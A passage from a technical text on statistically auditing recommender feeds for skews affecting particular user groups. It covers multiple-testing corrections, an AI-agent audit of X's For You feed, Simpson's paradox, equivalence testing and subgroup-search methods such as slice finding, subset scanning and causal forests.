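With more than two groups, an auditor can test all the effects at once. In *Nonparametric Tests for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) distinguish the hypothesis that a treatment has no average effect in any group from the hypothesis that it has the same average effect in every group.

The table shows the effects of two invented ranking changes on four groups of equal size. Each estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point.

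| | Ranking change 1 | Ranking change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the four groups (points) | +3, −3, +1, −1 | +2, +2, +2, +2 |
| Average effect | 0 | +2 |
| Statistic for "no effect in any group" (significant above 9.5) | 20 | 16 |
| Statistic for "same effect in every group" (significant above 7.8) | 20 | 0 |

To test the hypothesis of no effect in any group, the auditor sums (effect / standard error)² over the groups. To test the hypothesis of the same effect in every group, the auditor first subtracts the average effect from each group's effect, then computes the same sum. A pooled test would miss ranking change 1 because the change's effects cancel out across groups. Ranking change 2 has the same effect on every group but still scores high on the first test, so a high score on that test doesn't show that effects differ between groups.

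Researchers usually report such results as an F statistic. For a list b of q estimated effects with covariance matrix V,

F = b′V⁻¹b / q.

When the estimates are independent, this is the sum of squares divided by q, so the test for no effect gives F = 20/4 = 5 for ranking change 1. If there are no real effects, F averages about 1. The matrix V matters when several groups share a comparison group, because an unusual comparison group shifts all of their estimates together.

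Crump and colleagues applied both tests to a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. The average effect on earnings was significant in only one of four counties. In three of the four, however, the tests clearly rejected the hypothesis that the programme had no effect on any kind of participant, and the effects differed between participants.

Like the chi-squared test on users' counts, a joint test is weak when very few groups are affected. Suppose an auditor tests 42 independent groups and only one has a real effect, three standard errors in size. The joint test would detect that effect about a quarter of the time, while testing each group separately, with a correction for 42 tests, would detect it about 40% of the time. An auditor who expects a skew in one or two small groups should plan both analyses.

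### Correcting for the number of tests

If an auditor tests 100 groups that all get equal treatment, about five will show a significant gap at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each group needs a p-value below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but misses many real effects.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict rule. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor declares significant. For m tests and a limit of q, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest position i at which

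p-value in position i ≤ q × i / m.

The auditor then declares that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth was for a reduction in deaths. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so only the first three results pass. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, the threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.0133, so the reduction in deaths passes too.

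The choice between the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule depends on what the auditor will do with the results. A researcher who wants a list of groups to investigate further can accept a few false alarms, so the Benjamini-Hochberg rule suits them. A regulator who might fine a company over a single group has more reason to use Bonferroni. Bonferroni also works without independent tests, which the original proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg rule assumes. Audits rarely have independent tests because they often test the same users on several kinds of content.

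### An audit of X with AI agents

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used these methods on X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They planned 1,120 test accounts, each operated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accounts followed 14 personas, which are descriptions of invented Americans that specify age, gender, location, race, education and political outlook. The researchers drew these traits from census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. Eight personas were left-leaning and six were right-leaning.

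Each persona had 80 accounts. The profile matched the persona on 20 of them, showed a different age on 20, a different gender on 20 and a different location on 20. The researchers set the age through the birth date, suggested the gender through the display name, and set the location by routing traffic through another state. GPT-4o got the same persona description for all 80 accounts, so it followed the same rules of behaviour whatever the profile showed. A difference between the feeds would therefore come from X's response to the profile, including any later effects of that response on what the agent clicked.

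From 5 to 28 November 2024, the accounts browsed both X's ranked For You feed and its chronological Following feed. For each post, the agent chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers recorded more than 200,000 post views and used software to label the posts. They counted a post as polarising if it set social groups against each other in moral terms, and as high-reach if its author had more followers than the median.

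The table shows amplification in For You compared with Following. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Content | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (n.s.) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
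| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | −17.0% |
| High-reach | 64.5% | +3.4% (n.s.) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

The overall figure for toxic content describes neither political group well. Morosini and colleagues tested the difference between the groups directly. The gap of 84.3 percentage points for toxic content remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but the gap for polarising content was not significant. The two groups' skews cancel out most clearly for high-reach posts.

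The percentages make the gap in toxic content sound larger than it was. If the accounts were spread evenly over the personas, the published figures imply that toxic posts rose from about 3.5% to 6.3% of what left-leaning accounts saw and stayed at a little over 4% for right-leaning accounts. So the two groups' ranked feeds differed by about two percentage points. The estimates also depend on only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning invented personas, and another set might have given quite different results.

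This comparison doesn't isolate X's response to ideology, because left-leaning and right-leaning agents followed different accounts and reacted differently to posts. For example, left-leaning agents may have opened the replies to toxic posts more often. The changes to displayed age, gender and location are a better test of how X treats people who behave alike.

### Effects of age, gender and location on X

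Morosini and colleagues measured these effects using algorithmic lift, the exposure rate in For You minus the exposure rate in Following. They first pooled all personas and estimated the effect of each of three traits on lift in each of six types of content. Two of the 18 estimates had p-values below 0.05. Accounts that displayed an older age got 0.8 points more lift in toxic content (p = 0.031), and accounts in more urban states got 1.6 points less lift in polarising content (p = 0.024). Neither result remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires the smallest of 18 p-values to be at most 0.05/18 = 0.0028 to pass by itself.

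The researchers then estimated a separate effect for every persona with the interaction model

lift = day + persona + sum of β(p, k) × W(p, k) + controls + error.

W(p, k) is 1 if the account belongs to persona p and has profile change k, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β(p, k) is the effect of that change on that persona. The terms for day and persona account for differences unrelated to the profile change, such as a burst of toxic posts on election night. With 14 personas and three changes, there are 42 coefficients for each type of content, or 252 in total.

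With 42 coefficients, F has to exceed about 1.4 to be significant at the 5% level. F ranged from 1.49 for polarising content (p = 0.022) to 2.02 for left-leaning content (p < 0.001). The results for all six types of content were significant, and they remained so after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction because the largest p-value was below 0.05.

Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's response to a profile depends on the persona. The F-tests alone don't prove this, because they test whether all the effects are zero, and a uniform effect could also make them significant. Opposite signs don't prove it either, because eight personas changed from male to female and six from female to male. If X gave all men 2 points more political content, the coefficients would be −2 for eight personas and +2 for six. But the pooled analysis accounts for the direction of each change, and a uniform effect of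 gender should have appeared there. The conclusion is therefore plausible, although the changes also differed in size. One persona's displayed age went from 18–29 to 30–49, and another's from 18–29 to 65 or over. A test for equal effects that adjusts for the direction and size of each change would be more convincing.

Of the 252 individual coefficients, 26 were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 13. The excess suggests that some effects are real, but the count doesn't show which ones. As many as half of the 26 could be false positives. Each persona's three profile changes share one baseline group, so the coefficients are related and the count could vary more than it would across 252 independent tests. Morosini and colleagues present these results as exploratory and rely on the joint tests.

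Many accounts failed X's verification, and only 826 of the planned 1,120 ran, leaving about 15 per cell instead of 20. Standard F-tests can give too many false positives with so few accounts per cell, so the results for polarising and right-leaning content, which have the largest p-values, are less secure than the rest. A randomisation test would check this by shuffling the profile labels among the accounts of each persona thousands of times, recalculating F each time, and counting how often it is at least as high as in the real data.

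GPT-4o was also an unusual user. It opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6%, followed only 13 authors during the whole experiment, and judged each post without any memory of earlier ones. The agents behaved almost identically in every condition, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison between profiles, but a real person might have been shown different amounts of toxic content. All the accounts were new, and X may rely more on profile details when it has little history for a user. The data are also two years old and come from the weeks around a presidential election.

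The audit shows that pooling results can hide effects on particular kinds of users, even when the auditor controls their behaviour. It doesn't show that X skews the feeds of a small share of its users, because more than half of the 14 personas were left-leaning and nobody knows how many real people resemble any one of them.

### Real users of X and their values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected each participant's For You and Following feeds. The study covered 19 values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. Participants said how important each value was to them, and a language model rated how strongly each post expressed it.

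For each participant, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between their values and the values that For You amplified among posts from accounts people followed. A correlation of 1 means that the feed amplifies a person's most important values most, and −1 means the reverse. The average was −0.15, so X tended to promote posts that conflicted with what users said they cared about. The average was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, a significant difference. In a second study, the averages were −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans.

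The accounts people chose to follow matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.30, and this didn't differ between the parties. So the partisan gap doesn't come from Democrats following accounts they disagree with.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain it. In code the company published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Democrats' likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies tended to go to posts that conflicted with those values (a correlation of −0.07, compared with +0.06 for Republicans). If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm may learn to show them more of those posts. This would be another feedback loop, but there is little evidence for this partisan difference in replies. Participants made 961 recorded likes, reposts and replies, and replies were 6.8% of engagement, which would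 be only about 65 replies. The researchers also recorded this behaviour after collecting the feeds, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

X may instead amplify the same values for everybody. The amplification estimates appear to come from a single analysis of all participants, in which posts about tradition and following rules did well and posts about caring did badly. If Republicans care more about tradition, such a feed would suit them better than it suits Democrats, even if the algorithm treated both parties the same. The agent audit fits this explanation in one respect, since X amplified right-leaning posts by almost the same percentage for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

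In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein says the cause could be a larger supply of right-wing posts on X, or a greater tendency among Democrats to engage with posts they disagree with. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, publicly confirmed that angry replies had caused people to see more such content, and said a July 2026 algorithm change had greatly reduced this. His statement supports the idea of a reply loop but doesn't explain the gap between the parties. Because of the change, an audit today might find a different gap.

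### Simpson's paradox

Dividing users into groups can also reverse a result. In the invented example below, an auditor compares how many diet videos teenagers and adults see.

| | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate of people who follow fitness accounts | 12% | 10% |
| Exposure rate of everyone else | 3% | 2% |
| Share who follow fitness accounts | 10% | 50% |
| Overall exposure rate | 3.9% | 6.0% |

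Adults see more diet videos overall, yet teenagers see more than adults both among people who follow fitness accounts and among those who don't. This is Simpson's paradox. It happens here because far more adults follow fitness accounts, and people who do so see many more diet videos. To compare like with like, the auditor calculates what each group would see if both had the same mix of users:

adjusted rate = sum over categories of (group's rate in the category × category's share of all users).

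If 30% of all users follow fitness accounts, the adjusted rates are 5.7% for teenagers and 4.4% for adults.

The adjustment can hide part of the recommender's effect if the recommender led adults to follow fitness accounts, just as correcting for how much people use a service can. It is safest to adjust for traits that the recommender can't have changed, such as age or country. The X audit avoids this problem in its tests of displayed traits by comparing accounts only within the same persona.

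A similar problem affects offline evaluation, in which developers test a new recommender on records of what users did under an old one. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, compared two algorithms on film ratings from MovieLens. On a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, algorithm A scored 0.373 and algorithm B scored 0.369, a significant difference. But on a subset containing 99% of the test ratings, B scored higher, by 0.350 to 0.339. A scored higher overall because of the remaining 1%, which came from four very popular films. On those ratings, A scored 0.695 and B scored 0.418.

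A really was better on the four popular films, so this is not strictly Simpson's paradox. It is still a useful warning, because a tiny part of the data decided the overall result and a significance test didn't reveal the problem. The data was divided by film rather than by user, but heavy users can dominate a share of views in the same way.

Jadidinejad and colleagues found better evidence that such results can be misleading. They used data from Yahoo's music service, where some users had rated songs chosen at random, so those ratings don't depend on what an earlier recommender showed. In one comparison, the algorithm that did worse on the random songs scored higher on the standard test. The order reversed when the researchers scored popular and less popular songs separately and weighted the scores by each group's share of the ratings. Across 104 versions of various algorithms, this method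 also raised the rank correlation with the random-song results from 0.62 to 0.71.

The method has to estimate how likely the old recommender was to show each item, and Jadidinejad and colleagues based this estimate on popularity alone. In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London (2023) warn that such corrections can fail when something missing from the data influenced both what people saw and how they responded. This also applies to an audit, where adjusting for fitness accounts won't help if the real difference between teenagers and adults is how late at night they watch.

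### When a test finds no difference

A small sample can produce a non-significant result even when the gap is large, so a company that cites such a result has not proved that it treats a group equally. In the X audit, the pooled effect of displaying a male name on the lift in political content was +0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.45 to +3.25. The data are compatible with no effect and with a rise of 3 points.

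Single personas give even less information. With about 15 accounts in each cell, their confidence intervals for toxic content would extend roughly 2 to 3 points either way, while the average lift was only 1.15 points. X could have doubled that lift for one persona without producing a significant result.

An auditor can use an equivalence test to show that two groups get similar treatment. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this for regulators. The auditor sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, and assumes the real gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. In the usual version, a company passes at the 5% level only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point either way, the effect of gender on toxic content in the X audit would pass, because even its 95% interval runs only from −0.69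 to +0.49. The effect on political content would not pass. But 1 point is a generous tolerance for toxic content, since it is nearly as large as the average lift. Passing the pooled test also wouldn't rule out larger effects on particular personas.

A tolerance also keeps an audit from reporting trivial gaps as violations. With a billion users, a gap of 0.01 points can be highly statistically significant and make no difference to anyone. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the main concern is a false accusation, from screening for possible violations, where the main concern is missing one. With a tolerance of 2 points, a confidence interval from 3 to 7 points is good evidence of a violation, and one from −1 to 1 is good evidence that the gap is acceptable. An interval from −1 to 5 is inconclusive. An auditor who is screening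 should investigate that group further, but a regulator couldn't use the result to accuse or clear the company.

Small groups will often end up in this undecided category. If exposure rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and there is no real gap, an auditor needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 1 point. For a group that makes up 1% of users, that means a random sample of about 43,000 people, unless the auditor oversamples the group. Groups defined by several traits, such as Amharic-speaking teenage girls, are even smaller. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a test that adapts to the size of each group, using a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. This makes the margin of error more accurate, but for a group of a dozen people it will usually still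 be too wide to show equal treatment.

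## Searching for groups nobody named

Testing a list of groups misses a skew when the list leaves out the trait behind it. An auditor can instead let a computer search through combinations of traits, but this produces many false alarms. Twenty yes-or-no traits give 40 groups defined by one trait and 760 defined by two. Even if the recommender treats all 800 groups alike, about 40 of them will show a statistically significant skew at the 5% level.

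With a Bonferroni correction, the gap needed for significance grows slowly as the number of tests increases. For 800 tests, it rises from about 2 standard errors to 4. Each of the 20 traits can be yes, no or ignored, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups, and correcting for all of them raises the gap to 6.8 standard errors. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given gap, the auditor then needs about seven times as many members of the group as for a single planned test.

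A bad baseline can cause more false findings than the number of tests. Many audits call a combination of traits special if it differs from the average by more than either trait alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails. If a language model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, then Muslim women are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference, further than either group, even though the two effects have only added up. The researchers built 150 artificial datasets of 738 groups in which no traits interacted. The usual rule, with a significance test that shuffles the identity labels, flagged an average of 66.1 groups per dataset. Comparing each group with the sum of its traits' separate effects flagged an average of 0.09, although rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale made every method less reliable.

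An auditor should report a group's skewed feed even if the group's high exposure is only the sum of two ordinary gaps. To claim that the combination itself makes a difference, the auditor also needs to compare the exposure with the additive baseline.

### An invented group to look for

An invented dataset shows how the search methods differ. It contains 5,000 users, each with 200 items and 20 yes-or-no traits. Street fights make up 5% of the feed for users who have a new account, watch mostly at night and follow nobody. For everyone else, they make up 1%. A tenth of users have new accounts, a fifth watch mostly at night and half follow nobody. These traits are independent, so 1% of users have all three. Measured exposure rates have a standard deviation of 2 points.

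The auditor knows none of this and sets aside a random half of the users before starting. The table shows what the other 2,500 users would look like on average.

| Group | Users | Exposure rate | Gap from everyone else, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account | 250 | 1.40% | 3 |
| Mostly at night | 500 | 1.20% | 2 |
| Follows nobody | 1,250 | 1.08% | 1 |
| New account, mostly at night | 50 | 3.0% | 7 |
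| All three | 25 | 5.0% | 10 |

There are 9,920 groups with up to three traits, so a Bonferroni correction requires a gap of about 4.6 standard errors. The gap for the full combination is well above that threshold, while the gap for every single trait is far below it.

### Slices and decision trees

Machine-learning developers call a subset of the data a slice, and they look for slices where a model does badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool that can search for these slices in two ways. In an audit, it would take a table of each user's traits and exposure rate and return a list of groups described in plain words, such as "new account, mostly at night".

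One way to search is to grow a decision tree. The algorithm tries every trait, splits the users on the one that best separates high exposure rates from low ones, and repeats this within each branch. On the invented data, it would usually split on new accounts first and reach the exact group two splits later. But new accounts stand out by 3 standard errors only on average, and one of the 17 irrelevant traits may do better by chance. The first split then puts about half of the group in each branch, so the tree finds parts of the group at best.

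A tree can also miss a skew completely if no single trait shows a gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are evenly and independently distributed, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so neither trait alone shows a gap that would trigger the tree's first split.

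Slice Finder's other option, lattice search, checks all slices defined by one trait, then all slices defined by two, and so on. It would find the black men and white women at the second step. According to *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021), it is slower than the tree but finds more problem slices. With 100 yes-or-no traits, there are about 1.3 million slices defined by up to three traits, a manageable number.

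Slice Finder looks for problem slices large enough to affect the model's overall accuracy, which suits a developer with limited time but is less suitable for this kind of audit. With a minimum size of 5% of users, the search on the invented data would exclude the affected group and might report new accounts at 1.4% instead.

### Why an empty search proves little

No search can check every group when groups can combine any number of traits, because 100 yes-or-no traits give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a yes-or-no decision for all groups in a rich class is as hard as weak agnostic learning, so no shortcut is likely to work in every case. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts an outcome somewhat better than chance, when perhaps no available rule predicts it perfectly.

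Auditing for unnamed groups is nearly the same problem as learning to predict what an item shows from the traits of the user who saw it. If some group sees more street fights than other people, knowing who belongs to it helps predict which items are street fights. Conversely, a rule that predicts street fights from users' traits picks out people whose exposure differs from everyone else's. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always solve the learning problem, even for groups defined by a simple list of required traits, so none can always solve the auditing problem either.

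This result is about the worst case. Developers use methods such as logistic regression and boosting on problems like this every day, often successfully. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to audit groups defined by 18 traits in a dataset on crime. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up work in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied the requirements for single traits but substantially violated them for combinations of traits.

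When a search finds a group, an auditor can check that group directly, however the algorithm found it. But because of the hardness result, a search that finds nothing may have missed a group that exists, so a company can't use an empty search as proof of equal treatment.

The groups that the search finds also depend on the quantity it maximises. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's gap by its share of the population. The small group on platform B then scores 59 points × 1% = 0.59 points, about the same as a group of half of all users with a gap of 1.2 points. This weighting favours large groups because estimates for small ones are unreliable, which is a fair reason. Measuring the gap in standard errors also accounts for this but penalises small groups less. By that measure, the small group on B scores about seven times as high as the large one.

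### Subset scanning

If a trait has many values, the affected group may cover several of them. For example, a skew might affect users in four of 30 countries. Thirty countries can form about a billion sets, and subset scanning finds the best one without checking them all.

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, used this idea in a method called Bias Scan, which finds groups whose predicted risks are too high or too low. Its score measures how much better the data fit if a group's odds are q times their expected value. When everyone has the same expected exposure rate p, and a group sees k street fights among n items,

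score = k × log(q) − n × log(1 − p + q × p),

using the q that gives the highest score. *Sparsity-based Feature Selection for Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (2022) describes the version where p is the overall average. On the invented data, where p is 1.04%, new accounts score 28, new accounts that watch mostly at night score 124, and the exact group scores 199. Half of the exact group would score about 99, because the score also rewards size.

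For a given q, each country adds k × log(q) − n × log(1 − p + q × p) to the score. This amount is positive only if the country's exposure rate, k/n, is above a cut-off that is the same for all countries, so the best set always consists of every country above some rate. The computer can therefore sort the countries by exposure rate, from highest to lowest, and check only the top one, the top two and so on, which takes 30 checks instead of a billion.

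With several traits, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Start from a random group.
2. Choose one trait, keep the others fixed, and find the best set of values for it by sorting.
3. Do the same for each of the other traits, and repeat until the score stops rising.
4. Start again from other random groups and keep the best result.

The restarts are necessary because one run can end at a group that no change to a single trait would improve. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) describes the same procedure, and *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) uses fast scanning to find the part of a protected class with the most biased predictions.

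To test the best group, Zhang and Neill simulated datasets without any bias and ran the whole search on each. The group's real score has to beat the best scores from these simulations, which accounts for the number of groups searched. Their simulation treats observations as independent, but in an audit, items in the same feed are not. An auditor would be safer shuffling complete sets of traits between users, which leaves each feed intact. However, shuffling also removes ordinary gaps for single traits, a weakness that Rahul and colleagues identified. The auditor can avoid this by giving each user an expected rate based on the separate effects of their traits, and testing against data simulated from those rates.

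In Zhang and Neill's artificial data, the lasso, a standard regression method, did better than the scan when all the bias was in one combination of traits. The scan did better when the same amount of bias was spread over several related combinations, detecting about 60% of cases compared with 25% for the lasso. A skew that affects several countries or age bands is more like the second situation.

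They also tested COMPAS, which predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, on 6,172 people. After they corrected the predictions for the number of earlier offences, the scan found that men under 25 had a predicted reoffending rate of 50% and an actual rate of 60%. It also found a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose predicted rate was 38% and actual rate was 21%.

The definition of that group of women included COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. It is hard to see why the predictions would be wrong at 3 and 6 but right at 4 and 5. The scan can choose any set of values, so it can fit a group to chance patterns in the data, and Kearns and colleagues criticise it for this risk of overfitting. The simulations partly address the criticism because they show that some bias probably exists (p = 0.035), but they don't show that the group's boundaries are right. Zhang and Neill can reduce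 the risk by penalising complicated definitions. In several other tests, they held out half of the data, and the groups they had found were still biased in the same direction there, but less strongly.

*Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) extended scanning to experiments, including effects that cancel out in a group's mean. The method gives each user under the new ranking a p-value for how unusual their exposure would be among people with the same traits under the old ranking. It then looks for the group with the largest excess of low p-values. Higher criticism tests for a similar excess across a whole platform.

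In simulations where the treatment changed outcomes but not their mean, this method still found the affected group, while causal trees and causal forests did little better than guessing. It also detected weak shifts in the mean better than they did. It mainly needs enough untreated users with each combination of traits. Twenty yes-or-no traits give about a million combinations, so an auditor would have to drop some traits or estimate the missing comparisons with a model.

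McFowland and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in Tennessee schools, where most researchers had concluded that a teacher's aide made no difference in a class of regular size. They ran ten searches, each on nine tenths of the data, and estimated the effect on the remaining tenth. The main group they found was second and third graders in inner-city or urban schools whose teachers had at least ten years of experience. In the held-out data, these pupils' scores rose by about 34 points on average. Three of the searches found exactly this group, and on average the ten searches agreed with it on 88% of pupils. Any two searches shared eight ninths of their data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent searches.

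### The worst group above a chosen size

An auditor may only want to know how bad things could be for any group above a certain size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate this without naming the group. They choose a set of traits and a minimum share of the population, α, and define the worst case as the highest mean loss for any group defined by those traits that makes up at least that share.

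This turns out to be a tail average, like the mean of the worst 1%, but of the exposure rates that users' traits predict. People with the same traits count as equally exposed, so random variation between them doesn't create a false tail. The steps are:

1. Split the users into several parts.
2. Leave out one part and train a model on the others to predict exposure from traits.
3. Use the model to rank the users in the part left out, and take the top share α.
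4. Average those users' actual exposure rates.
5. Repeat for each part and average the results.

Steps 3 and 4 simplify a formula from Li and colleagues that corrects the predictions using the actual values. The correction matters because the highest predictions tend to be too high.

On the invented data, a perfect model would give a worst case of 5% for groups of at least 1% of users, 3% for groups of at least 2%, and 1.4% for groups of at least 10%. The same calculation can start from an acceptable mean and find the group size above which every group passes. If a regulator accepts a mean of up to 2%, that size is 4% of users. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness.

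The certificate depends on which traits the auditor has. Suppose the auditor of platform B knows only whether each user is a fan of combat sports. Fans are 5% of users and include 8,000 of the 10,000 people with a 60% exposure rate, so the mean rate among fans is 9.9%. The estimated worst case for any group of up to 5% of users is then also 9.9%, even though 1% of users have a rate of 60%. A poor model can also make the estimate too low by ranking the wrong people at the top.

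Estimates are also less certain for smaller groups. In one of the theoretical guarantees, the possible error grows in proportion to 1/α. The main simulation used an α of 30%, but with 5,000 users and an α of 0.1%, the estimate would depend on five people.

### Causal forests for experiments

After a company tests a new ranking on random users, it can look for the users the change affected most. A causal forest predicts the effect for each user by averaging many decision trees. *Evaluating differential air quality impacts of prescribed fire and wildfire* (2026) explains that an ordinary forest chooses splits that separate high outcomes from low ones, while a causal forest separates large effects from small ones. If the outcome is 10% for boxing fans under both rankings but rises from 1% to 3% for new accounts, an ordinary tree may split on boxing, while a causal tree will split on account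 age.

The method takes each user's traits, ranking and exposure rate, and predicts an effect for each user. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) used it to find out which unemployed people a state programme helped most. The state had randomised people separately each week, so the researchers trained a separate forest for each week.

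A causal forest doesn't define a group, so McFowland and colleagues had to invent their own rule for turning its predictions into one. In their simulations, the group identified by the forest included many unaffected people, while single trees found only part of the affected group. The results may understate the forest's performance because they depend on that rule.

It may be better to use the forest only to rank people. The company trains it on part of the experiment, ranks the remaining users by predicted effect, and compares exposure between the experiment's two arms among the top 1%. With 100,000 held-out users, that is about 500 people in each arm. If exposure rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. Suppose the real effect is 10 points, but only one in ten of the top-ranked people belongs to the affected group. The average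 effect across the top 1% is still 1 point, or about three standard errors.

*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) lists recent uses of causal forests, from studying returns in online shops to matching patients with surgeons. Snap, which runs Snapchat, has its own large-scale system for estimating how effects vary between users, and *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) lists targeting and advertising measurement among its subjects. A company with such a system could also apply it to exposure to harmful content. Outsiders rarely have suitable data. Morosini and colleagues randomised the displayed traits of their accounts on X, so their data suit a causal forest, but with only 14 personas there are few combinations of traits to search.

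### Starting from what people were shown

All of these methods require the auditor to choose which user traits to examine first. An auditor can instead start with the feeds, find people whose feeds are unusual, and then look for traits those people share.

The simplest search ranks users by exposure rate. Many of those at the top will be there by chance, so the auditor should select users with one week's items and measure their exposure with another week's. In the earlier example of 10,000 users with 50 items each, the rule flagged 137 ordinary users and 46 skewed ones, all with a measured rate of at least 6%. On a new batch of items, these 183 users would average only about 2%.

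The auditor then compares the traits of the highly exposed users with everyone else's. On platform B, fans of combat sports would stand out. That is a strong lead, but "fans of combat sports" would be a misleading name for the group because only 16% of those fans are highly exposed.

If the auditor doesn't know which category of content to look at, a clustering algorithm can group people with similar feeds. This works less well for small groups, because clusters usually follow the largest differences, such as music versus sport, and a group of 1% of users can be hidden in a large cluster. Clusters can also be hard to interpret. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) therefore requires a slice to be coherent as well as to have a high error rate. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) makes the same point about images, since a random set of misclassified images has a high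 error rate but the images probably have nothing else in common.

Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021), in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, developed a method for recommenders that starts with all users in one cluster. At each step, it splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most into two, according to users' traits. The original method had no test for whether the worst cluster differed from the rest by more than chance. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, added such a test, using separate data and a Bonferroni correction.

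### Confirming and describing the group

Whatever method produces a candidate group, the safest test is on users who played no part in the search. The auditor writes down the group's exact definition, then applies it to the held-out half of users. At this stage, the correction for multiple tests has to cover only the few candidates that remain, so the auditor can use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction in the search and remove the false alarms by testing on the held-out half.

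Suppose the search on the invented data produced two candidates. One is the true group, with a measured rate of 5.4%. The other is a group defined by three irrelevant traits, with a measured rate of 2.5%, nearly 4 standard errors above average. Among 9,920 groups, chance alone should produce about one gap that large. The table shows plausible results for the held-out half, including groups that differ from the true one by a single trait.

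| Group in the held-out half | Users | Exposure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three irrelevant traits | 25 | 1.1% |
| New account, mostly at night, follows nobody | 25 | 4.9% |
| Same, but follows somebody | 25 | 1.2% |
| Same, but watches mostly by day | 100 | 1.0% |
| Same, but with an older account | 225 | 1.1% |

The irrelevant group's estimate falls back to average. The true group's estimate also falls slightly, as estimates for the top result of a search usually do, but the gap is still nearly 10 standard errors. Changing any one trait removes the skew, so the description needs all three. The traits' separate effects would add up to a rate of only 1.6%, so the skew comes from their combination.

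Random splitting doesn't rule out accidents that affect both halves of the data. If one viral video reached new users that night, it is in both halves, and the skew it caused will also appear in the held-out half. Repeating the test with items from a later week would reveal this. The auditor should also avoid giving the group a broader name than the data support. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model can do badly on a slice but well on the full set of cases the slice seems to represent. If most people in the group happen to be students, the auditor would have to test students in general before writing that students are recommended more street fights.

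### Traits the auditor cannot observe

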